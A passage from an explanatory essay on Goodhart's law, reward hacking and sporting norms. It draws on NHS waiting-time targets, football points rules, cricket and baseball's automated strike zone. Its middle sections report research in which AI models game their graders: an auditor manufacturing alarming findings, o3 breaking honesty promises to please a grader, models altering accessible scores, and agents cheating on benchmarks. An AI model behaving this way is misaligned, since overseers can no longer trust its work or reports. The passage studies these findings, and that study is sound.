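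*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is just the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure, and that Goodhart's law should be about things going unexpectedly wrong. That seems fair for the case in the table, where more searching always helps, but less fair when the errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses the same model and finds only a weak effect with normal noise. But if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. For example, if a database credits a League Two striker with 90 goals in a season, that number is more likely to be a typing error than a real total, and a system that searches for the highest number will find such errors first.

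### Unfamiliar territory, broken causes and other people

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a range where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary basketball prospects, taller players tend to be better, but a system that searched the whole population for the tallest person would probably find somebody with a growth disorder who has trouble running. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this can happen because the measure rests on a simplified model that was accurate enough only for ordinary cases, or because the process changes, as when a gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. A superhuman system is especially prone to this failure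 because it finds options that no human has tried.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a correlation and the action changes the relationship. In American football, teams that run the ball a lot tend to win, largely because teams that are already ahead run to use up the clock. A coach who orders more running plays from the first minute will increase the number of runs without getting the lead that usually produces them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a system that scores answers may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

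A measure can stop tracking its goal even when the person using it understands perfectly how the two are related. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner puts windmills where the wind is strongest, but enough windmills in one place slow the wind.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. If a club pays midfielders a bonus for each completed pass, they will complete more passes, but many of those passes will go sideways. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where people exploit a measure the principal is using anyway from "cobra effects", where the principal's own incentive creates the problem. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

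The mechanisms often occur together. The midfielders are acting adversarially, and the bonus does more damage once they pass so safely that the old data linking completed passes to good midfield play no longer apply.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a goal without producing the outcome the designer wanted. AI researchers call it reward hacking when the goal is a training reward. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The standard example is a boat-racing agent that OpenAI trained in 2016. It circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

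In a more recent case, an AI played the role of an official. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI auditors to investigate other AI models for bad behaviour. When they rewarded the auditor based on a score for how concerning its investigation was, it learned to manufacture alarming findings. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit, but the researchers also had to include models with no bad behaviour to find in the training so that the auditor would not raise false alarms.

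Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a complete rule for how to act. Let $\tilde J(\pi)$ be the expected total of the proxy reward under policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi)$ the expected total of the true reward. The proxy is unhackable on a set of policies if, for every pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set,

$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{implies} \quad J(\pi') \ge J(\pi).$$

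A proxy is reliable for a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward. If the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random in any proportion, hardly any proxy is reliable. A reliable proxy must then rank policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant and so gives every policy the same score.

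An agent's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies. If two reward functions point in different directions, some change in behaviour raises the total for one and lowers it for the other. An agent that can mix its actions freely can always make such a change from some starting point.

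The situation is better when there are only a few options. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, in corrected form, a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues. For any reward and any finite set of policies whose frequencies don't all lie on one line, there is another non-constant reward that ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable. A club that lets its software choose among five fixed game plans might have a safe imperfect measure, though the theorem doesn't help the club find it. The guarantee disappears if the software may blend the plans in any proportion.

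The definition is very strict, since one bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no competent system would choose either of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to what a principal would ask. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy:

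$$J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The noisy scouting score passes this test if its picks are better than those of the human scouts it replaced. But the test requires someone to estimate the true reward independently of the proxy, and the principal adopted the proxy because the true reward was hard to estimate.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the early 2000s, the National Health Service (NHS) in England ran a large experiment with measures in which people did the optimising. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how the government published a yearly star rating for every NHS trust, a body that runs, for example, a group of hospitals or an ambulance service. Each rating summarised about 50 targets, and a few key ones, including waiting times, mattered most. Managers with poor results risked public shame and losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern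 Ireland had no such system, which makes them a useful comparison.

Reported waits fell sharply. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By April to June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, even though more people were using them. Before the ratings, some ambulance trusts reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By the end of the first year in which 75 per cent was a key target, the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

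Some of this reported improvement was not real. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes, and their records showed a suspicious number of arrivals just within that limit. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. Others met a 12-hour target for finding emergency patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

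In the worst case, one large hospital met its target for new outpatient appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments for eye patients. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think this is probably an underestimate. This is partly an omitted-attribute failure, because no target covered follow-up care. The altered ambulance times are a purer case of a measure no longer tracking its goal, since a prompt ambulance was exactly what the government wanted.

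Because nobody audited the figures systematically, Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real. Patient surveys offer a rough check. In 2004/05 the official share of emergency patients seen within four hours was 96 per cent, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported waits that short. Two years earlier, the survey figure had been 69 per cent. So waits probably got shorter, though by less than officially reported.

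Later assessments are also mixed. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* quotes the health writer Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the approach worked in England. The page promotes research by Bevan, an LSE professor, but the comparison with the rest of the UK supports Timmins's view on waiting times. According to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, the economist Graham Cookson found that the targets cut key waiting times at the expense of other measures of quality, such as how often patients had to return to hospital.

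### Models that learn to please the grader

Hospital managers knew what the inspectors counted, so they could deliberately manipulate it. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside the possibility that an AI model would do the same to its own measure, because the models in its experiments were too weak. It is no longer safe to assume that AI models are too weak to do this.

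*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models learn to aim at the grader's judgement instead of the task, which it calls reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a model that aims at the task behaves the same as one that aims at a good grade whenever the grader rewards doing the task. Telling them apart requires changing what the model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

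The researchers did this by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader prefers a certain behaviour, $f$, while some other authority $D$, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the result is the gap

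$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ D \text{ wants not-}f) \;-\; R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ D \text{ wants } f).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The test needs a second authority because a model that learns only that the grader likes short code may reasonably infer that users like it too. To check the method, the researchers also trained models to please one known authority, and on short programming tasks the gap correctly identified which one.

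Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to complete a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
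| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also followed the grader's preference more on harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, on average across 14 sets of tasks. The versions differed little when the choice was between two authorities other than the grader. Training that taught a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

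The experiment covers only coding tasks and versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, and the strength of the trend varies from task to task. The documents may also have effects beyond the beliefs they were supposed to instil. In the early version, both sets made broken promises much rarer, perhaps because they brought honesty to the model's attention. The finding may not generalise to other models either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. That was one person's small course project, but it counts against treating reward-seeking as an inevitable result of RL.

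Whether the habit spreads beyond graded work matters to an institution. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would do such things only when the prompt said that a grader would score it and the grader was clearly visible. An AI referee whose league reviews its decisions is in something like a graded setting all the time.

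This problem can occur even when results are good. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models in four test environments learned tricks such as overstating their confidence in their answers or altering a score they had access to. In some cases, their ordinary performance stayed level or improved as the trick became more common.

### Why training spreads such habits

Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking grows because it works in many different tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, makes this sort of argument quantitative. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it against several training set-ups and models.

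The core idea resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where selection is the only thing changing a trait, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $\bar z$ is how common the trait is, and $w$ is how strongly training reinforces an attempt. Suppose half of a model's attempts have the trait, and attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time with it and 40 per cent without it. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, 60 per cent of the next round will have the trait, and 69 per cent of the round after that.

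A trait doesn't have to cause success to spread during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* simulates a model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer has a hidden quality that sets its chance of a reward, and a trait that tends to accompany quality but doesn't affect the reward. The trait still becomes more common over training. The simulated model is a table of numbers, not a language model, but the result shows that a grader can reinforce a habit it never rewards. Redwood Research's "behavioral selection model" focuses on the other case, in which a pattern of thought spreads because it causes the behaviour that training selects.

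A trick that works in one game is reinforced only in that game, but reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader checks and doing it, can be reinforced in every game. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework therefore predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win out even if it is very rare at the start. If this holds for real systems, developers face a trade-off, because variety is also a standard way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

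The pressure can evidently be resisted, at least for open cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark in which the security company Gray Swan gave AI agents 25 scenarios with chances to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward-hacking rate of 0.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a rate of 4.1 per cent, while models from several other developers had double-digit rates. Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero, because agents meet such chances many times a day. At 0.8 per cent, an agent that met 200 of them a day would still cheat about 11 times a week.

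## Tactics that obey the rules and break the norms

People hated the way Wickersham won because it defeated the purpose of the contest, not because of a bad measure. A system can fail this way while achieving its principal's goal and breaking no rule. People organise football leagues to see teams play football against each other, and a team that wins largely by preventing play defeats that purpose, however many points it collects.

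These tactics exploit gaps in the institution's rules, whereas specification gaming exploits gaps in the principal's own instructions. Specification gaming usually harms the principal, but here the principal may be pleased, and the harm falls on opponents, spectators and organisers. Gaps in the rules are usually covered by norms, which are unwritten expectations about how to compete that people enforce through disapproval rather than penalties.

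### Are G2OAT's tactics legal?

Martinez describes G2OAT as a manager with no attachment to norms that people had taken for granted. Its players target opponents' physical weak points and use various other tricks. The table compares these tactics with the remedies available in real football.

| Tactic | Available remedy | Why it can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Players take turns to foul | A free kick each time, and a yellow card for a player who keeps offending | No single player fouls often enough to get the card |
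| Players waste time when ahead | A yellow card for delaying a restart, and added time | The referee has to decide what was deliberate, and added time doesn't restore an opponent's momentum |
| The team comes out late for the second half | A fine for the club | The fine is tiny compared with the value of promotion |
| Sprinklers soak chosen parts of the pitch at half-time | None in the general laws of football, though a competition can require even watering | Opponents find it harder to control play there |
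| The bench waves flags with opponents' faces on them | Perhaps a warning for unsporting conduct | It unnerves the players shown |
| Team-mates stage a fight | A yellow card for unsporting conduct, or a red one for real violence | It interrupts an opponent's good spell |

Only the sprinklers and the flags clearly fit the definition, because fouls and time-wasting are offences. *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage* (del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons, 2009), a study of Spanish football, classes both as sabotage that a referee can punish. *Strategic rule breaking* (2019) treats time-wasting as rule-breaking that is advantageous because enforcement is incomplete.

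G2OAT treats the penalty as a price. Suppose a foul gains a team $b$ on average, and the referee punishes it with probability $p$ at a cost of $c$. The foul is worth committing whenever

$$b > pc.$$

Sharing the fouls among the players lowers the chance of a yellow card without reducing the benefit. So the definition also needs to include offences that players commit openly because the penalty is too small or too rare to deter them. It still excludes bribing a referee, which depends on secrecy and carries a ruinous penalty.

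### People do this too

Human footballers also foul by calculation. According to INSEAD Knowledge, top players can judge almost instantly whether an attack is dangerous enough to justify a foul. They were 12 per cent more likely to foul when their team was ahead, which was more than was strictly rational. An AI that calculated better might therefore foul less than people do when ahead.

In a one-day cricket match in Melbourne on 1 February 1981, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. A batter can normally score six from one ball only by hitting it over the boundary without a bounce. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told the bowler, his brother Trevor, to roll the ball along the ground underarm, because nobody could hit a rolling ball that far through the air. The batter, Brian McKechnie, blocked it and threw his bat away in disgust. *Optimized for Something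 other than Winning*, an essay about cricket's norms, points out that underarm bowling was legal at the time. The authorities then banned it from one-day internationals, and the Laws of Cricket now allow it only if both teams agree before the match.

In 1994, the rules of a football tournament gave a team a good reason to score an own goal. Barbados and Grenada met on 27 January in the last match of a three-team qualifying group for the Caribbean Cup, and only the group winner would go through. Yates explains in *Losing to Win* that Puerto Rico had beaten Barbados 1–0 and lost 2–0 to Grenada. If Barbados won, each team would have one win, and goal difference would decide the group. Grenada started the match at +2 and Barbados at −1, so Barbados had to win by at least two goals. A one-goal win would leave Grenada ahead, +1 to 0, while a two-goal win would put Barbados ahead by the same margin.

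The organisers wanted exciting matches, so they ruled out draws. A tied match went to extra time, in which the first goal ended the match and counted as two.

Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. A 2–1 win would eliminate Barbados from the tournament. They could have spent the last few minutes trying to score against a team that only had to defend. Instead, they scored an own goal, which made it 2–2 and gave them all of extra time to score a goal that would count double. Losing in extra time would be no worse than winning 2–1, since either result meant elimination.

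Grenada could now qualify by scoring at either end, because a 3–2 defeat was as good for them as a 3–2 win. Their players tried to put the ball into their own net, and Barbados had to defend both goals until full time. Barbados then scored in extra time, won 4–2 and went through. If the extra-time goal had counted as one, the own goal would have been pointless, because Barbados could have won only 3–2.

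The women's doubles in badminton at the 2012 Olympics had a similar flaw. Pairs first played in groups, and their group positions determined their opponents in the knockout rounds. China's top pair, Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang, had already qualified when they played their last group match. Losing it would keep them from meeting another strong Chinese pair before the final, so they tried to lose, and so did their South Korean opponents. Another South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair then both tried to lose their match, because the winner would face Wang and Yu in the next round. Players hit serves into the net while the crowd booed.

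The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs under its code of conduct, which required players to use their best efforts to win. The players had therefore broken a rule, though a vague one. But the format had made losing the better way to pursue a medal, so the federation changed the format too. At the 2016 Olympics, pairs that finished second in their groups went into a further draw, so nobody could pick an opponent by losing.

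Barbados came up with the tactic of deliberately scoring against itself in the closing minutes of a match. A superhuman planner would probably have found that tactic when the organisers published the rules.

### Three points for a win

A change to football's points system gives the clearest evidence of what happens when people get a stronger reason to win. In most leagues, teams used to get two points for a win and one for a draw. FIFA, football's world governing body, wanted more attacking play and more goals, so from 1995 leagues around the world gave three points for a win.

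The change had two opposite effects on a team's incentives. Suppose two teams are level near the end, and one is deciding whether to attack with everything it has. Let $a$ be the chance that this produces a winning goal and $d$ the chance that it lets the opponents score one. Under the old system, a winning goal gained one point and a losing one cost one point, so attacking paid if $a > d$. With three points for a win, the gain is two points and the loss is still one, so attacking pays if

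$$a > \tfrac{1}{2}d.$$

But a team that is a goal ahead now loses two points instead of one if the opponents equalise, so it has twice as much reason to disrupt their play.

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, studied how Spanish teams responded. They compared league matches before and after the change, then subtracted any difference they found for the same teams in another tournament that kept the old incentives, because football might have been getting rougher anyway.

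Attacking effort rose, as FIFA had hoped. In *Tras la senda de Galileo*, his later account of the research, Palacios-Huerta reports more shots on goal and more corners. But fouls and yellow cards also increased, and the number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. Attendance also suffered, and teams that did more to sabotage their opponents drew smaller crowds when they played away. Spoiling tactics therefore also hurt the home club, which lost spectators because of how its visitors played.

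Del Corral and colleagues questioned the choice of seasons, 1994/95 and 1998/99. Squads had changed a lot in between, and a new rule in the later season made tackles from behind punishable by a red card. The rule should have applied in the other tournament as well, so the comparison probably removes some of its effect. To avoid the problem, they compared the last season in which a win earned two points with the first in which it earned three, and counted red cards, which hurt a team much more than yellow ones.

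| State of the match for the offending team | Red cards per match, 1994/95 | Red cards per match, 1995/96 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Red cards for teams in the lead nearly doubled, as expected from the incentive. The raw figures don't adjust for how long teams spent in the lead, but the increase remained in statistical models that did.

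Other studies support the finding about goals. *The Law of Unintended Consequences in Soccer* found fewer draws but no more goals in a large sample of European leagues from 1990 to 1997. *Does the Three-Point Rule Make Soccer More Exciting?* (Lee and Parinduri, 2016) found no evidence of more goals or more decisive matches in Germany. The evidence on fouling is narrower, since both fouling studies described here used the Spanish league. Still, the players in that league were human, knew the norms and had reputations to protect, and a single extra point for a win was apparently enough to make them play dirtier.

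### How people fill the gaps in a contract

Frederick never told G2OAT to be a good sport. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that such omissions are routine and largely unavoidable. They compare an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation, and economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write one.

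Contracts have gaps because some situations are impossible to foresee, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify everything that matters. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

Contracts between people work even though they leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from AI safety research, in which a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person working for the same reward would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't mention it.

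The written contract is only part of the agreement, which also has implied terms that come from law and shared norms. A worker who smashed the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or simply feel ashamed. Both sides know this in advance, so the employer can leave vases out of the contract and still expect the worker to avoid them.

A football manager works under two incomplete agreements of this sort, one with the club and the other the league's rulebook, which is in effect an agreement among the clubs. A human manager fills gaps in both with much the same norms, and so usually shows some sportsmanship even if the owner forgets to mention it.

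Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI would have to predict which actions a community would condemn in the circumstances, and count that condemnation against them. They consider programming the community's norms into the AI as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because norms depend so heavily on context. For example, people may not care that a robot carrying boxes breaks a vase if the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, but they may care a great deal if the patients believe the vase is sacred.

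These abilities are separate, and G2OAT seems to have only the first. It can predict people's reactions, for example that a flag with a player's face on it will put that player off.

Another remedy economists have for incomplete contracts is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of running it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret this, for an AI, as rewarding it for the wider results of its work. A club could reward its AI manager for sponsorship, attendance and good publicity as well as points. The AI would then have a reason to drop a tactic that sponsors complained about only if the complaints reduced its reward by more than the tactic increased it.

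Human agents also fill the gaps imperfectly. Greg Chappell knew cricket's norms as well as anyone, and his brother still rolled the ball.

### Do language models absorb the norms?

G2OAT's sporting director describes its football education as value-neutral. A large language model, by contrast, learns from vast amounts of human writing, including match reports, complaints about diving and decades of argument about the underarm ball. Such a model could very likely predict what supporters would think of a staged fight.

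Whether it would act on that prediction is less certain. The 2026 experiment by Højmark and colleagues on OpenAI's o3 is relevant because keeping a promise is one of the most basic norms. Late in training, the model could keep its promise to be honest, but whether it did depended largely on what it had read about its grader. Gray Swan's benchmark from the same year is more encouraging, since the best models rarely took the chance to cheat.

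But these experiments involve broken promises and cheating, which are easier to recognise as wrong than the sprinkler. The sprinkler is legal and helps the principal, and some people would call it clever. A closer test would put a model in charge of a simulated team, tell it only to win, and count how often it used legal tactics that supporters despise. Repeating the test with an added instruction to play fairly would help distinguish ignorance of the norm from indifference to it. If the tactics disappeared, the model had known the norm but not applied it unprompted.

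### Change the rules or keep the norms vague

Many people who love sport see nothing wrong with legal tricks. In a 2023 match between England and Australia, the England batter Jonny Bairstow stepped forward because he thought play had stopped, and the Australian wicketkeeper, Alex Carey, threw the ball at the stumps and got him out. Nobody on the field disputed that Bairstow was out under the Laws, but the captains disagreed about whether Carey had respected the "spirit of cricket", an idea of fair play that the preamble to the Laws mentions but doesn't define precisely.

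One reader of *Optimized for Something other than Winning* replied that Carey had a right, and arguably an obligation, to exploit the mistake. On this view, the point of a game is to do everything the explicit rules allow to win, and if that makes the game dull, the organisers should change the rules. Basketball brought in a shot clock after a team took the lead and then just passed the ball around. The National Football League adjusts its rules between seasons, often after a team has found an exploit. VoxEU's *World Cup football and game theory* shows that some rules for reallocating spare places in qualifying tournaments can reward a deliberate defeat, and that organisers can write rules that don't.

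This view fits the Barbados match well. The team did what its supporters wanted, and a sensible tournament rule would have prevented the farce. Written rules are also fairer in one respect, because players can know in advance what they may do.

Organisers usually change the rules only after somebody has exploited a gap in them. The NFL can wait until the end of the season because its coaches find a limited number of tricks in a year, but an AI might find far more. New rules can also create new gaps, as did the Caribbean Cup's double-value goal and the third point for a win, which were both meant to make football more exciting.

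The essay argues that cricket benefits from keeping its norms vague. If the authorities wrote the spirit of cricket into the Laws, players would look for the best tactics the new wording allowed. As the commenter Richard Ngo puts it, authorities who write precise rules move first, while a vague standard lets them move second and judge what players have done. The norm can lead players to give up an advantage the Laws allow. India's captain, MS Dhoni, once withdrew an appeal against the England batter Ian Bell, who was out under the Laws, and let him bat on.

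Vague norms also let the people in a sport decide how to treat a new tactic. Cricketers came to accept the switch hit, in which a batter changes stance as the bowler runs in. They have never quite accepted the legal tactic of "Mankading", in which a bowler runs out a batter who has left the crease too early. By custom, the bowler warns the batter first.

Another reader objected that vagueness doesn't prevent optimisation, because a clever player can learn to predict what the public will tolerate. The essay's author accepted this in principle, and claimed only that the spirit of cricket "resists" such gaming because predicting or persuading a whole public is much harder than exploiting a written rule. That difficulty is a reasonable defence against human cricketers, but a weaker one against more capable players.

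G2OAT wouldn't even need to persuade anyone, because a norm can restrain it only by affecting points. A league could give norms that effect by letting a panel deduct points afterwards for conduct it considered unsporting, much as badminton's federation disqualified players under its vague rule about best efforts. G2OAT would then have reason to avoid whatever it expected the panel to punish. But the panel would have to be hard to fool, and the clubs would have to accept that they couldn't always know in advance what would lose them points.

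## How officials and the people being judged adapt

If a panel docked points for unsporting conduct, clubs would soon study its rulings. If it punished one club for soaking the pitch, the others would avoid doing that and look for tactics it had not yet ruled against. An AI official faces the same problem, because its designers test it on how people behaved before it was introduced, and introducing it gives those people a reason to behave differently.

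### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative if making it influences the predicted outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term to machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Merton's self-defeating predictions are also performative, but they make the predicted outcome less likely.

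Let $\theta$ stand for a predictive model, $D(\theta)$ for the cases that arise once people have responded to it, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's error on a case $z$. The best model minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

where $\theta$ appears twice because the model both judges the cases and influences them. An organisation that retrains its model on last year's cases ignores the second role. It may eventually reach a model $\theta_S$ that is the best one for the cases it has itself brought about:

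$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the cases that arise under its use gives no reason to change it. A different model might still do much better once people had responded to it. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if people respond weakly enough. The condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the cases shift when the model changes, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ measures how fast the slope of the error can change. When people respond weakly, the stable model is also close to the best one.

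Strategic classification is the case where people deliberately change what the official sees. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, treat it as a game in which the official moves first by publishing a rule $f$, which gives 1 to anyone it accepts and 0 to anyone it rejects. A person with features $x$ then presents whatever features $y$ maximise

$$f(y) - c(x, y),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. The official's task is to choose the rule that will sort people correctly after they have done this. It is the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, except that the official expects it and plans accordingly.

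### An exam with inflated scores

Suppose candidates' ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, an exam measures it exactly, and an examining board wants to pass everyone with an ability of at least 70. It sets the pass mark at 70, so 30 per cent should pass. Candidates then discover a coaching course that raises scores by up to 10 points without improving ability. Everyone with an ability of at least 60 now passes. That is 40 per cent of candidates, and a quarter of those who pass have an ability below 70.

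The board can raise the pass mark to 80. Only candidates with an ability of at least 70 can reach it, so the right 30 per cent pass again. But those between 70 and 80, who used to pass without the course, now have to take it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calls this extra effort required of qualified people the social burden, and shows that officials who become more accurate by anticipating gaming generally increase it.

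The higher mark also makes sense only if everyone can afford the course and is willing to take it. If only half of the candidates take it, the board has to choose between two kinds of mistake.

| Who can inflate | Pass mark | Candidates who pass | Unqualified candidates who pass | Qualified candidates who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone | 70 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
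| Everyone | 75 | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| Everyone | 80 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Half | 70 | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| Half | 80 | 25% | 0% | 5% |

All percentages are shares of all candidates. In the last row, the candidates who fail unfairly are those with abilities between 70 and 80 who were too poor or too scrupulous to take the course.

A board that only learns from past results might never try a pass mark of 80. Say every candidate can inflate their score by up to 10 points but adds just enough to pass. With a mark of 70, everyone with an ability between 60 and 70 scores exactly 70. When the board finds out how weak these candidates are, it raises the mark to 71. Next year the people bunched at 71 have abilities from 61 to 71, and most of them are still too weak, so the mark goes up again. Once the mark reaches 75, half of the people bunched there are qualified. Failing them all would cause as many mistakes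 as passing them all, so a board that minds both kinds of mistake equally has no reason to raise the mark further. It stays at 75 and wrongly passes 5 per cent of candidates, although a mark of 80 would wrongly pass nobody.

### Baseball's measured strike zone

In baseball, a pitch that the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an area over home plate. Otherwise it is a ball. After three strikes the batter is out, and after four balls the batter gets a "walk", which means advancing to first base without having to hit the ball. The Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) rules on a pitch only when a player challenges the umpire's call.

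The machine's zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate. Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, puts its top at 53.5 per cent of the batter's height and its bottom at 27 per cent. The site's *ABS Dashboard* gives its width as 17 inches, the same as the plate. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps the ones it wins. Once it has lost two, it can't challenge again unless the game goes to extra innings, when it gets a challenge at the start of each inning.

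ABS runs on Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball precisely but doesn't learn. The same pitch to the same batter gets the same ruling in April and September, whatever players have done in between. Unlike the examining board, which keeps adjusting to its candidates, ABS stays the same, and only the people around it adapt.

KSL carries the Associated Press's figures for the whole 2026 season. Players made 10,557 challenges, about 4.35 per game, and won 5,686 of them.

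| Challenges | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 54% |
| By catchers | 59% |
| By batters | 49% |
| By pitchers | 40% |
| In innings 1 to 3 | 61% |
| In the ninth inning | 40% |

Players challenge only the calls they think are wrong, so the 54 per cent is not the umpires' error rate. In the first month, even the least accurate regular umpires got about 91 per cent of calls right, according to Associated Press' *Walks and game time up through 1st month of MLB's robot umpires* (2026).

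The low success rate in the ninth inning doesn't mean that players judge pitches badly when they are tired. If overturning a call is worth $G$ to a team and losing a challenge costs it $L$ in later opportunities, a player who thinks the call is wrong with probability $p$ should challenge when

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}.$$

In the first inning, $L$ is large. By the ninth, a team may have no reason to save its challenges, so even one that will probably fail is worth trying, and players made more challenges in that inning than in any other. Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, gave players much the same rule: "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have."

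Challenging well helped teams win. Baseball Savant estimated that challenges gained the Cincinnati Reds a net 16.8 runs over the season and lost Cleveland 13.4. At the usual rate of about ten runs to a win, that gap is worth about three wins in a 162-game season, though Cleveland still reached the play-offs. Challenges rose from 3.76 per game in March to 4.61 in September, mostly because catchers made more of them. Some players still didn't use them, and Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times without making a challenge.

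Games seem to have got slightly longer. In the first month, the average nine-inning game took 2 hours 42 minutes, five minutes more than a year earlier. The league attributed 64 seconds of the increase to ABS, and some of the rest may come from the extra walks.

### Where the extra walks came from

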